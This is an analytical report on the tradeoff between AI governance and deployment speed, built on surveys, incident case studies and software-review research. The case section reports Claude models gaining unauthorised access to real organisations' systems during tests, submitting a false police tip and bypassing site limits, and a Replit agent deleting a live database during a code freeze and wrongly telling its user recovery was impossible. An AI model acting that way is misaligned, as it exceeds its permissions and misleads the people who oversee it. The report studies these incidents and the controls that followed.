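Suppose a strict review takes three weeks and catches 80% of the faults in the projects it covers, but 30% of projects avoid it. It then catches 56% of all faults. A two-day review that catches only 60% of the faults in the projects it covers, but that only 5% of projects avoid, catches 57% of all faults. The quick review catches slightly more faults with much less delay, and it lets the company monitor 95% of its projects instead of 70%. This assumes that the projects avoiding review are as risky as the others. If the riskiest projects are the most likely to avoid it, the strict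 review does even worse.

The surveys support only part of this argument. They show that people bypass governance and give some reason to think that slowness is a cause, but they don't show that bypassing leads to failures. Of the same 202 people EY surveyed, 36% said an AI incident had caused material harm to their company. A first test would be to compare incident rates between companies that had bypassed governance and the rest, although companies that deploy more AI probably have both more bypassing and more incidents.

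EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), published in March, reports that 52% of department-level AI initiatives at technology companies run without formal approval or oversight. The poll covered 500 US business leaders in technology, according to CIO Dive. Some departments may have skipped approval because it was slow, but others may never have had to ask for it. For the second group, even a quick approval step would add delay.

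EY's September survey also found evidence for formal review. Of the companies that put deployments through an assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. But the problems could range from a missing document to a dangerous permission, and the figure doesn't show how many would have caused a failure.

### Better controls and better results

Several surveys link stronger controls to better business results. In February 2026, KPMG surveyed more than 1,750 senior leaders of transformation projects in 20 countries. It reported that organisations that embedded governance, trust and accountability in their decisions and workflows tended to perform better. Only 24% of respondents had integrated risk management into strategy and the technology lifecycle. 28% tracked operational or revenue outcomes linked to trusted AI, so most had little data for judging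 whether governance had improved their results.

The most detailed comparison comes from an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, reported on December 3 in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*. EY found that only 6% of respondents, or about 105, were from organisations that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

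| | Full controls | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Named time or cost savings on tasks as a leading benefit | 64% | 39% |
| Prevented every incorrect agent action from taking effect, among those that had seen one | 77% | 62% |
| Would let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% |
| Would let agents handle regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% |

The last two rows matter most for the question of speed. According to the savings argument, good monitoring lets an organisation remove approvals. Organisations with full controls were indeed more willing to do so, but they may have bought better controls because they already wanted to give agents more freedom. In that case the controls may still have been necessary, but buying them wouldn't make a cautious organisation more willing to remove approvals.

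The savings figure is weaker evidence. Respondents chose among benefits and did not report hours saved, so a leading benefit need not be a large one. The same person also described both the controls and the benefits. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 organisations are well run, and that 20% of these have full controls and 80% name savings as a leading benefit. Among the other 800, 2.5% have full controls and 30% name savings. Even if controls have no effect on savings within either group, 63% of the organisations with full controls would name savings, against 39% of the rest, almost exactly as in EY's survey. The result would be the same if the 200 were not well run but had optimistic managers who answered every question favourably.

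An earlier survey has the same weakness and also leaves out the underlying percentages. EY (2025) surveyed 975 top executives and found that those whose companies had real-time monitoring were 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. That could mean 33% of them did, compared with 20% of the others, or 83% compared with 50%.

IBM (2026) makes the largest claims, crediting organisations that design control into their AI systems with "significantly stronger performance outcomes". In Davison's account of the survey of 2,000 technology executives, these organisations have 25% fewer incidents than those relying on manual governance and deploy 16 times as many agents. That works out to about one twenty-first as many incidents per agent. Controls alone are unlikely to achieve that. A company with 16 times as many agents probably uses many of them for small, safe tasks, or counts agents differently.

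IBM's survey allows a rough estimate of how much time a company would save by having fewer incidents. Organisations had an average of 54 incidents in the previous year in which a person had to correct something an agent did. About nine were severe, each taking more than four hours to contain, for a total of at least 37 hours. A company with 25% fewer incidents than average would avoid about 13, two of them severe. If a severe incident takes four hours to contain and a minor one takes half an hour, that saves about 15 hours a year. Fewer than 200 five-minute reviews would use up that time, though automated controls would take much less. The savings would also be larger if they included time lost to repairs and to the restrictions that follow a failure.

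Counting failures can also make good oversight look bad. Sinch, a communications technology company, found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent after deploying it. The figure was 81% among organisations with mature governance. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* suggests that these organisations can see when something breaks. They may also deploy more agents, or have tightened their governance because of an earlier failure. A rollback can be a success for oversight if the alternative was leaving a faulty agent running.

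### Fewer plans to remove human approval

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed its readers in July and August 2026 about letting AI agents change production systems, the live systems that customers and staff use. It asked whether their organisations already allowed some of these changes based on automated evaluations alone, without human review, or were engineering their systems to allow this within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share in either position fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

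The 56% combines present practice with plans. In August, 32% already allowed such changes for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% were building towards doing so. The sample was also small. About 118 of the 140 respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents, so the 56% represents about 66 people. Each survey drew a separate group of readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the surveys did not track any company's plans from one month to the next.

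The fall can't be explained by a change in the sample that Plumb notes: final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of respondents in July and 53% in August. In July, 88% of decision-makers allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, which implies about 65% of other respondents did. If each group had answered as it did in July, the larger share of decision-makers would have raised the August total to about 77%. But the figure for decision-makers also fell, to 61%.

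The samples may have differed in other ways, however. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt a tool or abandon a plan for autonomy that quickly, so much of both changes probably comes from different people answering. The share expecting human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability barely changed, from 31% in July to 30% in August.

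If companies did become more cautious, failures may be one reason. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before deployment, 61% said that within the past year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. A company with that experience has good reason not to rely on automated evaluation alone. The survey doesn't establish that these failures made companies more cautious, though. It would help to know whether the companies that had them were also the ones that kept human approval.

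### What the sponsors sell

Most of the sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they describe.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| OneTrust | AI governance software | Governance requirements slow or complicate AI projects |
| Monte Carlo | Agent monitoring | Companies that deploy too early expect to rebuild |
| IBM | Governance software and consulting | Built-in control goes with fewer incidents |
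| EY | Assurance and consulting | Formal reviews find problems |
| Sinch | Communications infrastructure | Satisfaction with communications infrastructure predicts success better than governance does |

Sinch's result shows how much the choice of questions matters, because a survey can find the best predictor only among the things it asks about, and few other sponsors would think to ask about communications infrastructure. OneTrust, which sells governance software, likewise benefits from evidence that companies need governance but that their current process is too slow. It released an earlier survey alongside new governance products, according to Channel Insider's *OneTrust Research & Product Updates Show Need for AI Governance*. In that survey, 44% of respondents complained of compliance reviews that came late in development and 37% of approval bottlenecks. Companies could also reduce bottlenecks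 by doing fewer reviews, which would not require new software.

Survey answers can also depend on how the question is worded. In its March poll, EY found that 85% of technology leaders put speed to market ahead of "exhaustive" vetting of AI. In Vanson Bourne's survey, 45% named strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while only 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. These results appear to conflict because each survey set a moderate option against an extreme one, and few managers want either exhaustive vetting or deployment as fast as possible whatever happens. CIO Dive's summary of the EY poll replaced "exhaustive AI vetting" with "AI governance", which makes the leaders sound much more reckless than their answers did.

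It can also be unclear which systems respondents have in mind. EY's March release defines autonomous AI as highly independent systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level. Few department-level projects would fit that definition, so many respondents were probably thinking of ordinary agents or chatbots.

A more useful survey would ask each company for dates from its most recent agent deployment: when the agent was ready, when someone approved it, when it went live, and when anyone paused or restricted it. Those dates would separate time spent waiting for approval from time lost after failures, a distinction similar to the one DORA's surveys of software teams make between lead time and recovery time. The sponsor could survey the same companies again after some had changed their approval rules, and compare how delays changed at those companies and at the ones that had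 kept their rules.

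## AI deployments that failed, and how their pace changed afterwards

For a few AI deployments, public records give some of the dates such a survey would ask for. These dates allow a first test of the claim that most of the time lost to a failure is spent regaining trust. The pauses and restrictions in the cases below ranged from almost nothing to 14 months, and the longest ended in closure. Their length was only loosely related to the damage done.

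### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Anthropic's failures in 2026 mostly involved agents it was testing, not agents its customers were using. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that two days later the company began searching the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Staff stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day they had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

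The earliest of these dated from April, so the evidence had been in stored records for about three months. Finding it took two days once somebody looked. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic says that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

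The search missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which happened in January but went unnoticed until August, when staff found it while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

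Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks. By the time the post was published on August 31, 39 days after the first pause, both kinds of test were running again and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting human review. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both slowing or pausing some work, but that neither was stopping.

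The main new control is an automated check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, and to state in each prompt what the agent may and may not touch. In their experiment, Yang and colleagues found large benefits from a similar statement of limits. Apart from the verification, these controls rarely make anyone wait.

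### The freeze that came first

These events seem to fit the savings argument well, since a short search in April might have avoided a much longer halt in July. But Anthropic had stopped some of its work that spring to improve its oversight, before any of these incidents came to light.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month because staff were creating new ones faster than its systems could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repair. In a separate effort that also began in April, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent ten 40-hour weeks on this,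 it took 60,000 hours. Axios mentions the criteria in its account of the response to the summer's incidents, but Anthropic says most of the security work came before the incidents.

The planned freeze therefore lasted about as long as the recovery from the failure. Part of any trust recovery is building missing controls, which takes time whether or not something has gone wrong. Acting earlier avoids the searches, repairs and notifications, and may let a company choose a convenient moment to stop. But it doesn't save the whole length of the pause, contrary to a simple version of the savings argument.

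The work done in the spring did not prevent the problems that summer. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In some cases, human reviewers had also dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives. Even so, the company suspects that its efforts prevented something worse. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that its monitoring or reviews had identified as flawed. In simulations, that model behaved much more dangerously than the company's public models. This is good evidence that flawed environments can make agents less safe, though it doesn't show how much time the freeze saved.

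### A false tip to the police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates the notification to October 7, so it took 81 days for the tip to be detected and the police notified. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's statement that nobody had informed them for months.

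Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the notification, covers a wider group of unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than those it had reported in July and September, but its response covered more of its work. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) adds that the cut applies to all of them until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

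This restriction is milder than the July halt because tests can continue offline, but it still affects any test of how an agent behaves on live websites. Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced a return to live access since, so the restriction would have lasted at least eight weeks by early December.

The smaller failure most likely drew a broader response because it was the company's third such disclosure in ten weeks. The military inspection standard described earlier also tightened checks after repeated failures, but it ended the restriction once the supplier had delivered a fixed number of good lots. The condition "until we can guarantee control" would be much harder to meet, because no number of uneventful tests can guarantee control.

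### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was testing it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. The agent deleted his project's live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change.

Lemkin noticed the loss himself and was posting about it by July 18. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but in a later post that day, which LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that it had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, but the accounts agree that he got his data back. According to documentation quoted in The Stack, a rollback also reverses database changes. Lemkin therefore had a way to recover the data, and he doubted it only because he relied on what he was told by the agent that had caused the damage. A company can avoid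 the delay this doubt caused by practising a rollback before it needs one.

On July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company had started that weekend to separate development databases from live ones automatically, and was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a written analysis of what had gone wrong.

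None of these accounts mentions a pause in Replit's service. That September, less than two months later, Replit released a new version that it advertised as able to work alone for up to 200 minutes. For the company, recovering trust took almost no time, even though the failure was embarrassing and widely reported. Some customers may have left or kept the agent away from live data, but the time they lost would not appear in any public record.

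Separating the databases makes the agent's mistakes during development less damaging, because the agent can no longer reach the live data. It doesn't help anyone catch more of those mistakes. In the five-minute example, reviewing every change became a waste of time once failures were easy to repair. Replit could therefore add a control and give its agent more freedom in the same few months.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off

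Amazon disputes much of what the press has reported about its outages. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption at its cloud business in December 2025. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than intended. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one cloud region in mainland China. It also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

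In March, after outages at Amazon's online shop, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the report, saying only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. Business Insider, citing internal documents, described a 90-day programme of stricter review for about 335 important systems and reported that an executive had called the new measures "controlled friction".

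The failure was easy to detect because customers notice at once when a shop stops working. Its cause is disputed, which affects which control makes sense. If an engineer's permissions were too broad, narrowing them would prevent a repeat without delaying anyone else's work. Requiring senior sign-off would delay many harmless changes too, and it is how DORA's "vicious cycle" begins.

A time limit makes such a cycle less likely. If each of the 335 systems has ten changes a week and an extra reviewer spends five minutes on each change, the reviews take about 3,600 hours over 90 days. That is a lot of senior engineers' time, but it probably costs Amazon less than several hours without sales. If the rule had continued indefinitely, it would have taken almost 15,000 hours a year, and reviewers would have had a strong incentive to start approving changes at a glance.

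### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis are a different kind of agent from a coding assistant, but they provide the longest record of how trust in an autonomous AI system recovers. Two companies were also running driverless taxis in the same city at the same time, so we can compare them.

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

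Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported that more than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash. At the meeting, staff tried to show a video over a poor internet connection and didn't mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide.

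Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. Its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In May 2024 it began testing in Phoenix with safety drivers behind the wheel, but it never again carried passengers without a safety driver. In autumn 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine over its incomplete reports of the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business on December 10, 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

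Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, also had failures in these years. It recalled software in 444 cars in February 2024 after two hit the same towed pickup truck, and in 672 cars that June after one hit a utility pole. A recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 cars that might hit gates and chains, and another that December concerned cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo updated the software each time and kept its service running, but the updates didn't always work at once. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cars were still illegally passing its buses after an update meant to prevent it.

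In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted the federal safety regulator the same day. The regulator opened an investigation, and the service continued. In February the company reported more than 400,000 rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, and raised $16 billion to expand. It has also reported a rate of serious-injury crashes 90% below that of human drivers in the same areas, based on 127 million miles without a driver up to September 2025. The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders can check the calculation using the crash data the company publishes.

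Waymo's openness may not explain the whole difference. Disclosure mattered to Cruise's suspension, because California's regulator gave misrepresentation as one of its grounds. But the regulator also concluded that Cruise's cars were not safe for public operation, and it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. It had already asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet that August, after a collision with a fire engine.

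The crashes also differed in severity. None of the failures behind Waymo's recalls injured anyone as badly as the woman dragged by a Cruise car in San Francisco, and any company whose car had done that would have faced a hard inquiry, however candid it was. Part of the difference in severity may reflect better technology at Waymo. Part may also be luck, since a human driver started the Cruise crash and cars rarely have to respond to someone trapped underneath them.

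Money probably played a larger part in Cruise's closure than in its suspension. GM cited the time and resources needed to expand the business, as well as growing competition. It expected the closure to save more than $1 billion a year, so waiting for trust to return had become expensive. Alphabet could afford to wait longer, and Waymo's continued growth helped it attract outside investors. Cruise might have recovered slowly if GM had been as patient.

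Oversight therefore explains part of the difference, most plausibly why regulators stopped trusting Cruise so quickly. Cruise's own monitoring had recorded everything, but its staff left out the worst facts when they reported to the regulator. This was a failure of accountability, so more cameras or faster alerts would not have helped.

### Six records side by side

| Case | Visible at the time | Time to detection | What stopped | Main controls added | Return to normal pace |
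|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | Stored transcripts, which staff only sampled | Up to about 7 months | Cybersecurity tests and riskier training | Real-time blocking, stronger isolation | Mostly within 39 days |
| Anthropic, police tip | A tip in the police website's records, marked as spam | Up to 81 days | Live web access in all internal evaluations | Changes to training | No announcement by early December 2026 |
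| Replit | Missing data | Short, since the user noticed | Nothing reported | Separate databases, a planning mode | No visible slowdown |
| Amazon | Outages | Immediate for the shop | Nothing reported, but changes faced more review | Peer review; senior sign-off (disputed) | Reported limit of 90 days |
| Cruise | Video of the crash | Within a day at Cruise, longer for regulators | All driverless service | Software recall | Never |
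| Waymo | Crashes and traffic violations | Varied | No long suspension | Software recalls, published crash data | Service kept growing |

In the table, the length of a restriction seems to depend more on when the people who imposed it saw a reason to lift it than on how quickly the problem was detected. Anthropic took months to find its cybersecurity incidents but had most of the affected work running again within six weeks, while Cruise knew about its incident within a day and never recovered. Anthropic had imposed its own restriction and could decide when its new controls were good enough. Cruise had to persuade regulators it had just misled, and then the public and its owner.

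This list can't be used to estimate how often failures lead to restrictions, because failures that are fixed quickly, such as a deleted database restored within hours, rarely make the news. Anthropic's incidents are public because the company reviewed millions of transcripts and published what it found, which a company without logs could not have done.

The cases also don't show how much time and labour earlier monitoring would have taken or saved. Anthropic believes that monitoring its logs would have exposed the problem sooner, which is surely right, but it doesn't estimate the labour of reading the alerts or the length of the pause that would have followed an earlier discovery. Comparing Waymo with Cruise doesn't isolate the effect of better oversight, because the two companies differed in too many other ways. A fairer comparison would need one company with many similar agents, some monitored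 closely and some not, and a record of how long each stayed restricted after the same kind of fault.

The cases suggest that the earlier arithmetic, which assumed a suspension loses two weeks of one person's work, used too short a period. If the loss is six weeks, close to the 39 days at Anthropic, a reviewer who catches only 15% of failures saves time overall when more than about 7% of failures are followed by a suspension, down from 22%. Even if only one failure in a hundred is followed by a suspension, the catch rate at which the five-minute review breaks even falls to about 34%. Nobody has counted the failures after which work carried on, so it is unknown whether the real share is nearer one in ten or one in a thousand.

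## Change approval, code review and monitoring in software operations

Companies argued about how approvals affect speed long before AI agents wrote code. Software teams release changes and repair failures often enough to count both, and a few large companies have run randomised trials of their own checkpoints. Most of this evidence concerns code that people wrote, so applying it to AI agents requires some care.

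### DORA on outside approval

The most cited finding comes from DORA, the research programme behind the delivery measures described earlier and part of Google Cloud since 2018. For its *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), DORA surveyed almost 1,000 people, many of them engineers and managers. They reported how often their organisation released the main application they worked on, along with its lead time and change failure rate. DORA then sorted the respondents into four levels of performance using cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar answers. The "elite" 20% reported releasing several times a day, and the lowest 12% between once a month and once every six months.

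DORA found that respondents with a heavyweight approval process, in which a senior manager or a body outside the team, such as a change advisory board, must approve significant changes, were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The usual reason for heavyweight approval is to lower the change failure rate, but DORA found no evidence that the two went together. Respondents were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers if their process was clear, meaning that people knew every step from submission to acceptance and were confident of getting through in good time.

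DORA concludes that outside approval makes delivery worse. But failed releases also lead to more approvals, as part of the "vicious cycle" that DORA itself describes, and this alone could produce the result. Suppose 120 of 1,000 teams are low performers. If 85 of the 120 were given an approval board because of their failed releases, and 396 of the other 880 have one for other reasons, then 17.7% of teams with a board are low performers, compared with 6.7% of teams without one. Teams with a board are then 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, even though the boards in this example have no effect.

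Company size could confound the results in the same way. DORA found that organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones, and attributes this to both heavyweight processes and tightly coupled software, in which one team's change affects many others. A large company with tightly coupled software would be slow even if it abolished its approval board. The survey can't separate these explanations because each respondent reported both approval practices and performance at the same time.

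The finding about failures is weaker than it sounds, because the survey is so coarse that it is unlikely to detect the kind of improvement that would justify a review. DORA reports a typical change failure rate of 0–15% for elite, high and medium performers, and 46–60% for low performers. In the running example, a careful reviewer cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.4%. That saves much more time than the reviews take, but both rates fall within the 0–15% range.

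DORA did find support for the friction argument's claim that extra approvals lead to larger, less frequent releases, which fail more often. An approval board could therefore cause about as many faults as it catches. But speed and stability haven't always gone together in DORA's data. Harvey recounts that in the first study, in 2014, change failure rate didn't correlate significantly with the other three measures, so the researchers left it out of their definition of performance.

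An outside board surely causes some delay, since changes have to wait for its decision. The survey also gives good reason to doubt that a board fixes a team's very unreliable releases. But the figure of 2.6 doesn't measure how much a board slows a team down.

DORA recommends replacing outside approval with review by a colleague, automated tests and monitoring. Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, and a colleague on the same team can do that if the development platform records the approval. Automated checks can also enforce limits that no colleague may waive, such as a ceiling on extra computing costs. The board would coordinate teams, improve the process and settle business questions, such as whether an early launch is worth the risk, rather than judge individual changes. DORA also wants the normal process to be quick enough for emergencies, which would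 remove a common excuse for bypassing it.

### The verification tax and the instability tax

AI has changed the balance between speed and stability in DORA's surveys. In 2024, people who used AI more reported slower and less stable delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which surveyed nearly 5,000 people that June and July, found that heavier AI use went with higher throughput but still more instability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget it was no surprise that throughput improved first, because teams under pressure to move faster put stability second. The delivery records from 2026 described earlier also show more output and more incidents.

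These surveys share the weaknesses of the 2019 one. They are also harder to interpret because DORA now counts the time to recover from a failed deployment as part of throughput, so a team whose deployments fail more often can still score well on throughput if it recovers quickly.

DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) tries to put a monetary value on the verification tax and the instability tax. The verification tax is the extra time people spend checking AI-generated code, partly because they don't trust it and partly because there is more of it. The instability tax is what an organisation loses because its software fails more often after it adopts AI. DORA's sample calculation covers the downtime part of the instability tax.

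| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments per year | 50 | 56 |
| Change failure rate | 5% | 6% |
| Failures per year | 2.5 | 3.36 |
| Downtime, at 4 hours per failure | 10 hours | 13.4 hours |
| Loss, at $100,000 per hour | $1,000,000 | $1,344,000 |

Of the extra $344,000, about $120,000 comes from deploying more often and $224,000 from the higher failure rate. The company could eliminate this extra loss either by catching 26% of the bad deployments before release or by cutting recovery time from four hours to just under three. Better monitoring and a practised rollback might speed up recovery that much without delaying any change.

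The same example can be used to estimate the cost of delay. DORA values each extra feature at about $165,000 a year, or roughly $450 a day. If every deployment carried one such feature, delaying all 56 by a day would cost about $25,000, while a single failed deployment costs $400,000. A review that delayed every release by a day would therefore break even if it caught about 2% of the failures, leaving aside the reviewers' labour and the larger batches that slow approval encourages.

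This result is awkward for a programme that advises against slow approval, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that downtime costs $100,000 per hour. At $1,000 per hour, a year's failures would cost about $13,000, and delaying every release by a day for review couldn't be worthwhile, even if the review caught every failure. DORA calls its calculations a "high-uncertainty estimate" and invites companies to enter their own figures.

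The calculation leaves out repair work and trust recovery. The example company, with 500 technical staff, gains about $11 million a year from the time AI saves. If a bad failure led it to switch off its AI tools for two weeks, it would lose about $420,000 of that gain, more than the added downtime costs. DORA doesn't price the verification tax separately either. It expects the tax to reduce deployments and lengthen lead times, and lists it among the causes of a temporary 15% drop in productivity. Over three months, that drop costs the example company $3.3 million, nearly ten times the downtime figure.

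### Shorter waits for the same review

A code change can spend days in review without anyone reading it. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) tested whether reminders would help at Microsoft. A program predicted how long each pull request should take and randomly assigned late ones to receive no reminder, a basic reminder, or a fuller one. For the fuller reminder, the program first identified who was holding up the request, and it held off if someone had just acted on it.

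| | Pull requests | Average time until closed |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 3,856 | 197.2 hours |
| Basic reminder | 4,117 | 112.6 hours |
| Full version | 4,383 | 77.7 hours |

Every pull request still needed review, yet the full version cut the time by 61%. Most of the delay for these overdue requests evidently came from people losing track of them, so abolishing review would have been unnecessarily drastic. The random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than DORA's surveys.

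The real gain is probably somewhat smaller. The same reviewers could have had reminded and unreminded pull requests in their queues. A reminder to deal with one might have made another wait longer, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Maddila and colleagues acknowledge that reminders don't reduce the total effort and that the reminded person's other work waits. Abandoned pull requests also counted as closed. The trial didn't study whether hurried reviewers missed more faults, so it shows that a checkpoint can be faster but not that it stays as effective.

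Just over half of the responses to the basic reminder were negative, often because it had gone to an author who was waiting for someone else. The full version got a positive response on 73% of pull requests. Microsoft then used it in 8,000 code repositories, but without a comparison group.

Routine code review can be quick. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed nine million reviewed changes at Google, where nearly every change needs a colleague's approval. The median review took less than four hours from start to finish, compared with published medians of about 15 to 20 hours for several projects at Microsoft, AMD and Chrome OS. Google's changes were small, with a median of 24 changed lines, and more than three quarters had only one reviewer. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

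Reviewers seem to take considerably longer to respond to larger code changes. At Google, the median wait for a first response was under an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. These figures are observational, and Google has unusually good tools and a strong expectation that people answer review requests promptly. Still, the difference suggests that a company whose AI tools produce larger pull requests could shorten its reviews by having those tools split the work into smaller ones.

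### Holding back only the risky changes

Many companies stop most software changes during holidays or major events, a practice called a code freeze. A freeze delays harmless changes along with harmful ones. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has gradually replaced code freezes with a more selective checkpoint.

At first, Meta's release engineers decided which changes could go ahead. Later, experts listed the parts of the code they considered most important, and the company held back changes to those parts. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared the experts' list with statistical models on past changes. The list would have held back 27% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. A model that scored each file would have caught 56% while holding back the same number of changes. Another model,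 which scored each whole change using factors such as earlier outages and the number of files, would have caught 61%.

Meta then used the scores in its winter 2023 freeze. It held back only 16% of changes, and developers got more than a third of those through by giving a reason. Compared with the previous year, 42% more changes went live and there were 52% fewer outages, or 66% fewer outages per change. Meta (2025) describes a similar period in 2024, when more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked went live with "minimal production impact".

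Going by these figures, Meta became both faster and safer by targeting its checks better. But comparing one winter with the one before can't isolate the effect of the scores, since Meta's tests, products and traffic also changed. The holiday count also leaves out any outages caused by risky changes that the freeze postponed until January.

The proportion of changes to hold back depends on how much harm a failure would do at the time. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) explain in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* that Meta holds back the riskiest 5% at weekends, when fewer engineers are available for repairs, and up to 50% when an outage would affect the most users. On historical data, their statistical model caught 19% of severe faults by holding back the riskiest 5% of changes, and 85% by holding back half. A language model trained on Meta's changes caught about 26% and 89% at the same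 settings. At the 5% setting, even the language model misses nearly three quarters of severe faults, so Meta still needs monitoring and rollback.

Meta has also tested whether extra review of the riskiest changes slows people down. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%, some of which were assigned an additional reviewer. Anyone who tried to go ahead without approval from that reviewer, or another recommended one, saw a warning that they could bypass by giving a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk line rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by 0.45%. This is strong evidence that a well-targeted checkpoint need not take much time. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the main result is based on failures predicted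 by Meta's risk model rather than a count of actual failures.

Amazon's video service has tested a similar model, but only on past data. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that Prime Video's freezes block every change, though only about 5% of changes have caused incidents. In the test, the model caught 78.8% of the risky changes, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged were risky. If 50 of every 1,000 changes were risky, it would hold back about 43 and release 957, of which about 11 would cause incidents. According to the paper, the model should allow a much narrower freeze "without compromising safety", but a full freeze would prevent those 11 incidents, at least while it lasted. Whether it is worth having 11 incidents during a live sports broadcast to release 946 harmless changes sooner depends on how bad the incidents are.

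### Error budgets

Teams can use risk scores to choose which changes to hold back, and an error budget to decide when to stop releasing altogether. Google's engineers described error budgets in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). An error budget works as follows for an online payment service.

1. The team chooses something to measure, such as the share of payment requests that the service handles correctly.
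2. It sets a target, here 99.9% over any four weeks.
3. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. If the service receives ten million requests in four weeks, 10,000 may fail. Equivalently, with steady traffic, the service may be completely down for about 40 minutes.
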